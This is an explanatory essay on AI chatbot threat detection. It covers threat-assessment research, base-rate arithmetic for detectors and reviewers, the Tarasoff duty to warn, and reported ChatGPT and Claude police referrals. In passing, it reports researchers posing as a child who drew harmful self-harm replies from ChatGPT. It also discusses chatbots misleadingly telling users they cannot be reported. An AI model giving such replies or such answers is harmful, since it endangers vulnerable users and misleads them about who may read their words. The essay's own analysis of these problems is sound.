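If Klat had used a chatbot, she might have asked it about court procedure, nursing jobs in Washington and shooting ranges in Virginia, all ordinary requests. A system that assessed each chat separately could have flagged only the remark about casualties. One with access to six months of chats might have detected that she was moving towards the people she was angry with.

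In 2012, the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and his colleagues described eight warning behaviours, which assessors use as signs that someone may be moving along the pathway. The table applies them to Dan, with invented examples.

| Warning behaviour | What a chat might show | What would be visible only elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway: planning or preparing an attack | He asks when Leah's workplace closes | A receipt for shotgun cartridges |
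| Fixation: a growing preoccupation with a person or cause | He brings up Leah in every chat for a month | He has stopped going to work |
| Identification: seeing himself as a soldier or as the heir of earlier attackers | He writes admiringly about a killer | Photographs of him posing with the gun |
| Novel aggression: violence of a new kind, perhaps to test himself | He mentions that he hit a stranger | A police report of the assault |
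| Energy burst: a sudden increase in activity related to the target | He sends forty messages in one night | He has driven past her house every day this week |
| Leakage: telling a third party of the intent | "I'm going to kill her" | He told a friend the same thing on Sunday |
| Last resort: a belief that violence is the only option and time is short | "I have to get them first" | He has given away his dog |
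| Directly communicated threat: a threat to the target or the police | He pastes in a text he sent her | The text on her phone |

A chat is good evidence of a person's target, plan and state of mind. It can also show changes that a friend may miss because they got used to them. If Dan complained about money in September, about Leah in October and about having nothing left to lose in November, anyone who read all three chats would see the progression.

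But a chat shows only what Dan chooses to type. Zhou may have invented his guns, and a man with a loaded shotgun can just as easily not mention it. Assessors check the story against other sources. Fein and colleagues list those they might consult, including relatives, landlords, coworkers, earlier victims, court files and mental health records, but a reviewer at an AI company can consult none of them.

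Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI had Van Rootselaar's violent scenarios. The police had visited her home over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily taken guns away, according to SFist (2026). She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, The Decoder reports. There is no sign that anybody had all of this information at the time.

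### What bystanders hear, and what they do

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used police files to examine 63 people who carried out public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013, excluding fights that had escalated. Thirty-five of the 63 (56 per cent) had leaked their intent, including seven of the eight who were under 18 and about half of the adults. One had talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family".

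People close to the shooters had usually noticed something wrong. They responded to worrying behaviour in several ways, and one case could involve more than one response. In 83 per cent of the 63 cases somebody had spoken to the future shooter about it, in 54 per cent somebody had done nothing, and in 41 per cent somebody had gone to the police. But no bystander had told the police about any of the leakage. Silver and colleagues suggest that people may have been afraid of overreacting, or may not have known what the police would do.

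A chatbot has an advantage over a brother because it has no loyalty to the user, and the company keeps an exact record of what the user said. However, most of the signs in the study appeared where no chatbot would be present. Other people had noticed worrying behaviour through speech in 95 per cent of cases and online in only 16 per cent. The online figure is probably higher today, since people can now confide in ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2013.

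Forty of the shooters had a particular target, and 22 of them had threatened or confronted that target beforehand. That is a far larger share than in the Secret Service study, perhaps because many of these targets were people in the shooter's life, and because the FBI researchers counted intimidating confrontations as threats. Nearly all of the 22 had done so in person, and only three had made a threat in writing or electronically.

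There is often time to act before a planned shooting. In the 34 cases where the researchers could tell how long the shooter had planned, 77 per cent had planned for at least a week. The study excluded sudden attacks, so this doesn't apply to a man who gets drunk and picks up a knife.

The figure of 56 per cent is the share of shooters who leaked. A reviewer needs to know instead what share of people who say such things go on to shoot anyone. To estimate that, researchers would also have to count the people who said similar things and did nothing. Silver and colleagues had no such comparison group, and they warn readers not to use their findings as a checklist.

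The U.S. Secret Service (2021) examined 67 thwarted plots against American schools between 2006 and 2018. In every case, someone, often another pupil, had noticed worrying behaviour and reported it. The plots involved 100 students, all of whom had taken some first steps towards an attack, according to TCTA's *Secret Service releases report on thwarted plots to attack schools*.

This is good evidence that a report can stop an attack while it is still a plan. But the agency chose plots that somebody had stopped, so the study would have missed a pupil who planned an attack, told no one and lost interest. It also can't show how many reports the same schools received about harmless pupils.

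### How well trained people sort threats

Schools have probably tested ways of sorting threats more than anyone else. Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia wrote guidelines that divide threats into two kinds. A transient threat is a bad joke or an expression of anger with no lasting intent to harm, as when a boy shouts "I'll kill you" on the basketball court and apologises ten minutes later. A substantive threat expresses an intent that outlasts the moment, which a named victim, a detailed plan or a weapon would suggest. If the school's team isn't sure, it treats the threat as substantive.

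In an early trial, teams in 35 schools used the guidelines on 188 threats and judged about 70 per cent of them transient. When researchers asked some months later, principals knew of no pupil who had carried out one of the threats. Cornell and colleagues later analysed 1,865 threats from 785 Virginia schools. Few pupils had tried to carry out a threat, but the odds of an attempt were about 12 times higher when the team had classified the threat as serious.

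So trained teams can tell the difference to some extent. The result may overstate their accuracy, though, because the same schools that judged the threats also reported what happened next, and a school may have counted a pupil who brought in a knife both as a serious case and as an attempt. The teams also intervened, so nobody knows what the pupils would have done if left alone. And unlike a reviewer at OpenAI, the teams could talk to the pupil who made the threat, the pupil's teacher and the pupil who was threatened.

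A model can use part of this method by asking Dan, after a few minutes, whether he still means what he said. But Dan can type "just kidding" with no effort, whereas a boy who apologises has to face the person he threatened. The guidelines' rule about doubt would also be burdensome online, because a reviewer there is nearly always unsure and would have to apply it to almost every case.

For ideologically motivated attackers, assessors use a checklist called TRAP-18. It combines Meloy's eight warning behaviours with ten longer-term features, such as a personal grievance and an ideology that justifies violence. Meloy and Paul Gill applied it to 111 lone-actor terrorists and found at least half of the 18 indicators in about 70 per cent of them. Since all 111 were terrorists, the study can't show whether harmless people would score lower. A later study compared 33 attackers with 23 people who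 had worried the authorities but had not attacked. Several indicators were clearly more common among the attackers, while others hardly differed. This result is promising, but the study covered only 56 people. Investigators also search a person's life much more thoroughly after that person has killed someone, so they find more indicators among attackers.

Researchers have far more evidence on general tools for predicting violence, mostly from studies of offenders and psychiatric patients. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled results for nearly 25,000 people. About 41 per cent of those whom a violence-prediction tool rated as dangerous went on to commit a violent offence, compared with about 9 per cent of those rated low risk. About a quarter of the people in these studies offended again. Violence is far rarer among chatbot users, which makes it much harder for a company to identify the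 dangerous ones.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom will attempt an attack in the coming year. A detector flags 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 80 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. These numbers are made up, and the last three are probably generous.

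The detector correctly flags 90 attackers, but it also flags about 100,000 harmless people, or 0.1 per cent of 100 million. The reviewers confirm the flags on 72 of the attackers and 1,000 of the harmless people. About 7 per cent of those 1,072 people would attack someone. The detector misses 10 other attackers, and the reviewers miss 18.

Multiplying odds gives the same answer more quickly. Before any flag, the odds that a given user is an attacker are about one to a million. The detector is 900 times as likely to flag an attacker as a harmless person (90 per cent against 0.1 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. The reviewers are 80 times as likely to keep a true flag as a false one, so a decision to keep the flag multiplies the odds by 80. Together, the two steps multiply the odds by 72,000, which raises them to about 72 to 1,000.

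The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | True cases among those kept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 of 1,072 | 7% |
| 1,000 attackers instead of 100 | 720 of 1,720 | 42% |
| 10 attackers | 7 of 1,007 | 0.7% |
| Detector catches 50% of attackers instead of 90% | 40 of 1,040 | 4% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 72 of 172 | 42% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% | 72 of 10,072 | 0.7% |
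| Reviewers keep 95% of true flags instead of 80% | 86 of 1,086 | 8% |
| Reviewers keep 5% of false flags instead of 1% | 72 of 5,072 | 1.4% |

Catching more of the attackers barely changes the share of attackers among the people the reviewers keep. Cutting the false flags raises it a lot, but the obvious way to do that is to make the detector stricter, which makes it miss more attackers. If a stricter setting cut false flags to 0.01 per cent but caught only half of the attackers, the reviewers would keep 40 attackers among 140 people, or 29 per cent. That share is much higher, but 60 attackers would get through instead of 28.

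The calculation also overstates the reviewers' accuracy by treating their judgement as independent of the detector's. Reviewers read the same words that triggered the detector. The false flags will include monologues by good novelists and messages from angry men who sound exactly like Dan, and reviewers may uphold far more than 1 per cent of those.

How well a detector can work depends heavily on how many attackers there are, and that number depends on what counts as an attack. The Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers* counts 208 people who committed deadly terrorist attacks on American soil between 1975 and 2025, or about four a year nationwide. A detector built only to find them would have almost no chance of succeeding. But the same analysis puts the chance of dying in an ordinary homicide at about 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 7,000 victims a year among 100 million Americans.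 That much larger total includes people killed by male former partners.

A detector meant to catch people like Dan would therefore have more true cases to find, but most killers never mention their plans to a chatbot. Suppose 5,000 users will kill someone and the detector flags only 5 per cent of them, or 250. If everything else stays the same, the reviewers keep 1,200 cases, of which 200 (17 per cent) are true. Their suspicions are right more often than before, but the detector and reviewers together miss 4,800 of the 5,000 killers.

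### What a 7 per cent chance justifies

In the original example, the cases the reviewers keep include about 14 harmless people for each attacker. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the harmless people. Most fire alarms are false too, but people still leave the building because waiting outside for ten minutes is a small inconvenience and staying in a fire could kill them.

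Suppose that a trained person phones all 1,072 people, asks how they are and offers help, and that this stops a quarter of the 72 attackers. The calls would prevent 18 attacks, and 1,000 harmless people would have had an unwelcome conversation. Most people would accept that, but a company should want much better odds before sending armed police to those 1,000 people's doors.

The same reasoning applies one stage earlier, where the flagged users include about 1,100 harmless people for every attacker. It would be clearly wrong to report them all to the police, but sensible for the model to ask each of them, "Are you thinking of hurting someone?"

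The question also works as another test, because attackers and harmless people will tend to answer it differently. If an attacker is ten times as likely as a harmless person to reply that he has a gun and is leaving now, that reply multiplies the odds that the person is an attacker by ten. In the example, it would raise a 7 per cent chance to about 42 per cent. Evidence that a police check finds outside the chat can also change the odds, as Zhou's texts to his ex-girlfriend did.

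Even a polite conversation can do harm. Fein and colleagues warn that an interview can make things worse for a desperate, suicidal man who has been stalking a former partner, because he may feel that time is running out and act before anyone can lock him up. They suggest the investigator may then need to protect the target or arrange for the man to go to hospital. An AI company can do neither, so in a case like Dan's the lightest response may not be the safest.

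### The people who read the flags

OpenAI says its reviewers look at whether a flagged chat breaks its rules and whether the user may carry out violence. A teenager who asks for bomb instructions as a dare has broken the rules but may not be dangerous, while a man planning an attack may ask only about closing times and break no rules. The company also says that users can appeal against a ban and that reviewers have limited access to information about users, which protects privacy but leaves reviewers less evidence to judge by. OpenAI doesn't say how many reviewers it has, how many flags they read, or how often they are right.

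Outside accounts suggest that too few people review these messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has millions of messages to go through and "cannot keep up with the disturbing content".

The search for distressed users is also fairly new. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigations team at first looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, and did not yet search chats for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

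People outside this team also read ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe people who read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. They see sensitive chats too, but their job is not to judge whether someone is dangerous.

The hundred thousand flags a year in the made-up example come to about 274 a day. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 46 hours, or six reviewers working full days. A service with a billion users would need nearly 60 reviewers, which a large company can easily afford. But if the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of users instead of 0.1 per cent, the service would need almost 600, and they would spend nearly all of their time on harmless people. A team that can't keep up may have too few people or too crude a detector, and outsiders can't tell which. Ten minutes is also very little time to review two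 months of messages, which is how long Zhou had been writing.

In September 2025, researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin used OpenAI's reporting form to complain about 20 harmful replies from ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of the complaints, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. A different team handles threats and may be much quicker, but ignoring what appeared to be a child's complaints about answers on self-harm gives people little reason to trust how OpenAI handles other reports.

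OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 800 a year. The reviewers in the example were worried about 1,072 people out of 100 million users. ChatGPT has several times that many users, so OpenAI refers a much smaller share of its users than the reviewers were worried about. The number of referrals doesn't show whether OpenAI is choosing its cases very carefully or missing a lot of them.

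SFist reports that Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should decide whether a threat is credible. He is largely right on the evidence from threat assessment, because the police can check whether Dan has a gun and the company can't. But someone at the company still has to judge credibility when choosing which of 100,000 flags the police should see.

A better model could make much of this easier because it could read two months of messages in seconds for every flag. But public tests of whether models can tell real danger from talk are very hard to find. The Center's test of ten chatbots measured only practical help, and Moore and colleagues' labels covered only whether a message expressed violent thoughts, so neither could show how well a model identifies people who went on to hurt someone.

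A useful test would need chats whose outcomes are known. Companies could collect some from their own referrals if the police reported back what they found. Zhou would count as a serious case and the man in Namyangju as a false alarm. A few hundred such cases, with names removed, would be enough to test whether a model sorts them better than the reviewers did.

Referrals alone would leave out everyone the system had missed, but a company can look for those people after an attack. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI says it did this after the Florida State University shooting, found an account it believed belonged to the suspect, and gave the information to the police. If OpenAI did the same for everyone charged with a serious attack, it could count how many had used ChatGPT, how many of those its software had flagged, and how many its reviewers had dismissed.

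## What follows when a conversation is reported

If a reviewer decides that Dan intends to carry out his threat, Leah's safety depends on what other people do with the report. American therapists have faced this problem for half a century, since a psychologist told the police about a patient who then killed the woman he had threatened anyway.

### The Tarasoff case

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help get Poddar into a mental hospital for observation. Officers detained him, decided that he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return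 Moore's letter, ordered Moore's notes destroyed, and stopped any further attempt to detain Poddar.

Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share a flat with him near her home, and on 27 October he killed her. This is the account her parents gave when they sued, as reported in the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976).

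The court held that a therapist has a duty to protect anyone a patient seriously endangers, if the therapist recognizes the danger or should have by the standards of the profession. This duty requires reasonable care, which might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else, depending on the case. Moore had told the police, but the judges thought that might not be enough, since he and his colleagues knew that Poddar was free and still didn't warn Tatiana Tarasoff.

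The therapists' side raised two objections that now come up in arguments about chatbots. The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The judges replied that the law requires ordinary professional skill, not perfection, and that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". The second objection was that patients won't speak freely without confidentiality. The judges accepted that few threats lead to violence and that therapists shouldn't routinely reveal them, but held that confidentiality must give way when disclosure is necessary to avert danger to others.

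Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He objected to making therapists liable for failing to predict one, and he doubted that the law should require more than a call to the police.

Most states followed California in some form. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) counts 23 states that imposed a duty by statute and about ten more that imposed one through court rulings. Another 11 jurisdictions allowed therapists to break confidentiality over a threat but didn't require it, and six gave no guidance. Many of the statutes are narrower than the original ruling. Arizona's, for example, requires an explicit threat of imminent serious harm to an identifiable person, from a patient who appears to have the intent and ability to carry it out. Dan's messages would meet that test once he mentioned the shotgun, but three weeks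 of violent scenarios with no named victim probably would not.

"Imminent" is as loosely defined for therapists as it is for OpenAI. Johnson and colleagues report that commentators have taken it to mean anything from a few days to several months, and that some advise therapists to focus more on whether the patient is able to carry out the threat.

### Whether the duty has cost lives

Critics predicted that the ruling would backfire because dangerous patients would stop talking. Edwards (2014) used homicide statistics to test this in *Doing Their Duty* and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised the homicide rate by 5 per cent, or about 0.4 killings per 100,000 people.

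An earlier version, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, describes the method in detail. States adopted their laws at different times, so Edwards could compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law, using figures from 1981 to 2003. Edwards controlled for nationwide changes, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, beer taxes and police spending. The effect was about seven percentage points larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers. That fits the theory, because a therapist can warn only a victim whom the patient has identified. The laws had no consistent link with car theft, larceny or robbery, so the homicide result probably doesn't just reflect a general rise in crime.

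Edwards suggests that patients hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment because they fear a report, and that therapists avoid patients who might get them sued. Either way, people miss out on treatment that might have calmed them down.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If the American figure is similar, homicides by this group would have to rise by about half to raise the total by 5 per cent. Some of the extra killers could be people who never sought treatment because of the law, but then many potential killers would have to know about the law.

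The timing is also a problem, because more than half of the mandatory duties on Edwards's list date from 1985 to 1991, when crack cocaine was driving up killings in many American cities. Edwards tried to adjust for this using drug deaths and cocaine arrests, but concedes that good measures of crack use are scarce. The list is also debatable because it counts Alabama and Georgia as having a duty based on hints from their courts. Johnson and colleagues note that another review, which did not count such hints, found 27 states with a mandatory duty instead of 33.

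Edwards found no clear effect from laws that permit a warning but don't require one. If patients' fear were the main problem, these laws should do harm too, because police can also come to a patient's door in a state with a permissive law. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether they do, so they don't establish that companies should be free to report threats but not obliged to.

Surveys of therapists give more direct evidence, but there is little of it. In a 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence. In a 1993 survey, 60 per cent thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. Edwards points out that therapists have a reason to exaggerate the harm done by a law that exposes them to lawsuits.

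Therapists don't always do what the law envisages, either. Johnson and colleagues cite San Francisco data suggesting that many commit a dangerous patient to hospital instead of warning the victim. Therapists may also worry about lawsuits more than they need to. Soulier, Maislen and Beck (2010), in *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, analysed 70 related court cases from 1985 to 2006, about three a year for the whole country.

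### Where the comparison with a chatbot fails

The California judges based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient. They reasoned that a therapist who takes on a patient accepts some responsibility for the people that patient threatens. They held that the campus police had no such relationship with Poddar and therefore had no duty to warn Tarasoff, even though officers had detained him. An AI company falls somewhere between the therapist and the police. It may have served Dan for months, but nobody there has met him or agreed to treat him.

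A court can judge a therapist by what other therapists would have done. Reviewers at AI companies have no licence, shared training or professional body, so there is no such standard for judging them. They also don't know how Dan usually talks. A therapist who has heard him say "I'll kill her" every week since March will notice when he says it quietly and gives a date.

Poddar's therapists had to decide about one man they knew, but an AI company's software flags many harmless strangers. Unnecessary warnings, which the court called a "reasonable price" for saving lives, would therefore do much more harm in total.

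How much harm a mistaken report does also depends on the response to it. The Supreme Court of California accepted unreliable predictions partly because a therapist can act on one without locking anybody up, for example by phoning a possible victim. For the same reason, it saw no contradiction with its recent decision requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit a man as a mentally disordered sex offender. The ruling is therefore a good precedent for a mild response to weak evidence, but not for an arrest.

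Police referrals by AI companies differ from *Tarasoff*, where the mild step was to tell the woman. OpenAI says that in some sensitive cases it may contact "others who are best positioned to help", but its account of the process doesn't mention warning the intended victim. The company often couldn't warn her, because it may know only Leah's first name and when she finishes work. The police can find her, so a referral about Dan should ask them to warn her as well as look for him.

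### What is known about AI referrals

From July to September 2026, OpenAI made over 200 police referrals. It says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it offers little evidence of this. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

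OpenAI linked to two news reports in support. One describes a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, accused of discussing with ChatGPT over two months how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The other covers a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, probably that of Darren Zhou.

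The farmer's lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The police file on Zhou also lacked the chatbot's replies. A court needs both sides of the conversation, because "yes, at the weekend" could refer to a plan or a story, depending on what the chatbot had asked. Outsiders also have reason to want the replies because they might embarrass OpenAI.

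OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives exact counts for some kinds of reports and requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports about child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports, and received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. It made more than 200 referrals in a single quarter, which suggests that most urgent contact between OpenAI and the police now starts with the company. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that it received only ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

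Anthropic's published figures help even less, because its report on government requests for late 2025 lists no emergency requests and omits the referrals Anthropic makes itself, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). The Tom's Hardware article, Downing's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (2026), reports that at least three such conversations are known to have reached the police since August.

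The Florida case is the best documented of Anthropic's referrals. According to the arrest report, as described in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), the woman told Claude at 5:10 in the morning on 26 September that she was going to attack the sheriff's office "right the [expletive] now". Her message about the new gun, at 1:07 the next morning, also said that this was the last chance. She was charged on 30 September, according to court records, and could face up to 15 years in prison.

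If she had meant "right now" literally, a charge four days later would have come too late to prevent an attack. She attacked nobody in those four days, which is some evidence that she didn't mean it, though people also postpone attacks.

Her remark that she uses AI like a diary may matter in court. The Florida law covers threats sent in a way that lets someone else see them. A paper diary in a drawer wouldn't normally count, but prosecutors can argue that a chat does because Anthropic's staff may read it. A user who doesn't know this may think she is writing only to a machine.

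The table sets out five referrals that reached the newspapers.

| Referral | What followed | What is known of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Florida (ChatGPT) | Guilty plea, eight years' probation | His ex-girlfriend had threatening texts from him, but his lawyer said he owned no guns |
| Farmer, Brazil (ChatGPT) | 54 days in custody, then a tag | His lawyer denies guilt |
| Woman in Lee County, Florida (Claude) | Felony charge | She wrote of a new gun, and later said she uses AI like a diary |
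| Man in Namyangju, South Korea (Claude) | Home visit with a tactical unit on hand, case closed | Police found nothing hazardous |
| User who threatened Dario Amodei (Claude) | No arrest by 4 September | He claimed to own a rifle, and later said he was joking |

None of these cases shows beyond doubt that a referral stopped an attack. Zhou's comes closest, because he was already frightening a real woman. Proving that an attack would have happened is hard, so a fairer test would be whether the police arrived to find a weapon, signs of preparation, or a victim who was already afraid. The Namyangju case fails that test and looks like a false positive.

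### Who should come to the door

A visit from the police can go badly. *The Washington Post* counted fatal shootings by American police officers for ten years from 2015, and about one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. Police meet huge numbers of people in crisis without shooting anyone, so the risk from a single visit is small. A company that sends officers to hundreds of homes a year should still take that risk seriously, particularly when it has reported that the person has a gun.

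Many American police forces give some officers about 40 hours of training on mental illness, in a programme that began in Memphis in 1988. Michael Rogers, Dale McNiel and Renée Binder reviewed the research in 2019 and found that trained officers knew more and felt more confident, but that there was little good evidence that the programme reduced arrests, injuries or the use of force.

Some cities send health workers instead of police to certain emergency calls. Denver began sending a mental health clinician and a paramedic in 2020. Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne found that reports of the minor offences the scheme targeted fell by 34 per cent in the areas it served, and they detected no rise in violent crime. A team like this would suit the mother who is frightened by thoughts of hurting her baby, but not Dan, because the Denver teams did not take calls that involved weapons or threats. A clinician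 could go to him with the police, or speak to him by phone once officers had made sure that he couldn't reach the gun.

Officers can also take away a gun without arresting its owner. Many American states let a judge order a dangerous person to give up his guns temporarily. Garen Wintemute and colleagues studied 21 Californian cases in which someone had sought such an order to prevent a mass shooting, and found that none of the threatened shootings had taken place. Without a comparison group, they couldn't tell how many would have happened without the orders. But such an order suits the evidence from a chat, because it makes an attack harder even when nobody can be sure the person was planning one. A 2013 New York law similarly lets the police remove guns from patients whom therapists have reported as likely to be dangerous, according to NCSL, an association of state legislatures.

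In Dan's case the shotgun belongs to his father, who could lock it up tonight if somebody rang him.

Relatives are often the quickest people to reach, and OpenAI's trusted contact could be one way to reach them. But the idea works less well for threats than for users who need support. Dan may have named Leah as his contact two years ago, when they were living together. A company would have to check that the contact isn't the target before sending anything, and even a safe contact might take his side or tell him the police are coming. But his sister could be at his door in a minute. It would make sense to ask for her help as well as calling the police, as long as this didn't put her in danger.

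A company that has just reported someone should normally leave the chat open until the police have reached him. But OpenAI aims to revoke a user's access as soon as it decides that he has broken a rule that justifies a ban. If it bans Dan while officers are still driving to his house, he loses the conversation that might have kept him at home, and he may guess why. Poddar had stopped seeing his therapist about two months before the killing, so nobody at the clinic could notice him getting worse.

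### What the user should know

American psychologists' code of ethics requires them to discuss the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, unless that isn't feasible or would do harm. Johnson and colleagues think a therapist should raise the subject again when a patient makes a threat. The therapist would ask whether the patient means it and explain that, if the threat is sincere, the therapist will call the authorities and the person in danger. They cite a survey in which therapists who had talked to the patient first said the warning helped the relationship or left it unchanged, while those who hadn't said it damaged the relationship. The survey probably overstates the benefit of talking first, because therapists are more likely to skip the discussion with a patient who is frightening or has walked out.

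AI companies disclose that they may report people, but not where someone in distress is likely to see it. OpenAI has explained its process in blog posts, and Anthropic's terms are in its privacy policy and support pages. Wilkins reports that the Florida woman apparently had no idea Anthropic's employees could read her chats. That is understandable, because a person who opens an app in a rage at five in the morning isn't going to look up the privacy policy.

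Users may not find out afterwards, either. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says that when the company takes action against someone's account, it "may notify" the user and give reasons. There is a good reason not to tell Dan about a referral while he still has the shotgun in the car, since he might leave at once. That reason no longer applies once the police have visited and found no danger. A user in that position should be able to find out what the company sent and ask it to correct any mistakes.

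A user may ask the chatbot, "Can you report me for this?" Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of how chatbots answer. The easiest answer is "No, I can't contact anyone." This is true for most chatbots but misleading, because software may already have flagged the conversation for people who can. An unqualified promise of privacy would be worse. A chatbot may not have information about whether the app it runs in has reviewers, but it could still say, "I can't contact anyone myself, but the company that runs this service may check chats for threats, and it can go to the police."

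This matters more when the model has been trained to win people's trust. Suppose it listens to Dan for ten minutes, names his feelings, and then asks whether he has anything he could hurt Leah with. The question is meant partly to help him, but his answer is also the strongest evidence in the file that goes to the police. The man in the kitchen tells the negotiator about the knife when she asks the same question, but he knows she works for the police. Dan might think he is confiding in something like a diary. If so, the model hasn't lied to him, but his mistake helped it get the answer, and the model's maker could easily have corrected that mistake.

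That doesn't make the question wrong, because Leah's life matters more than Dan having a false impression for a few minutes. But that reason is a weak excuse for leaving every user with the same impression for months, when one sentence at the start would correct it.

Companies could reply that the sentence would silence the people who most need to talk. There is some evidence for this. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to an on-screen interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it. Part of a chatbot's appeal is that nobody seems to be there, so a notice that staff may read the chat will probably make some people more guarded.

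The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian teenagers. When the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 53 per cent said they would be willing to come back, compared with 62 per cent when the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions and 72 per cent when the promise was unconditional. Even a promise with exceptions was better than saying nothing. However, the teenagers were only imagining themselves as the patient, and they weren't asked about killing anyone.

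Even a severe warning stops fewer people from talking than one might expect. American police must tell a suspect in custody that they can use what he says against him, yet nearly four in five suspects agreed to talk in the more than 180 interrogations that the criminologist Richard Leo studied in the 1990s. Detectives are skilled at playing the warning down, and a suspect can't leave the room as easily as Dan can close an app. Still, upset people often want to tell their side of the story more than they want to be careful.

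The wording of the notice probably matters a lot. "We may share your data with law enforcement" could frighten the mother into silence, because it doesn't tell her what would lead to a report. A better notice might read: "Software checks chats for threats. If our staff believe someone is about to be seriously hurt, we may tell the police. We don't report people for having thoughts that scare them." She could read that and keep typing, as long as the last sentence was true.

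The company could also say how rare reports are. If ChatGPT has 800 million users, OpenAI's current rate is about one referral a year for every million users. A report is much more likely for someone who has just named a victim and a time, and Dan might well stop typing if he read the notice at that moment. Showing it to him on the day he opened his account would do much less harm. He might have forgotten it by tonight, but the company would at least have told him.
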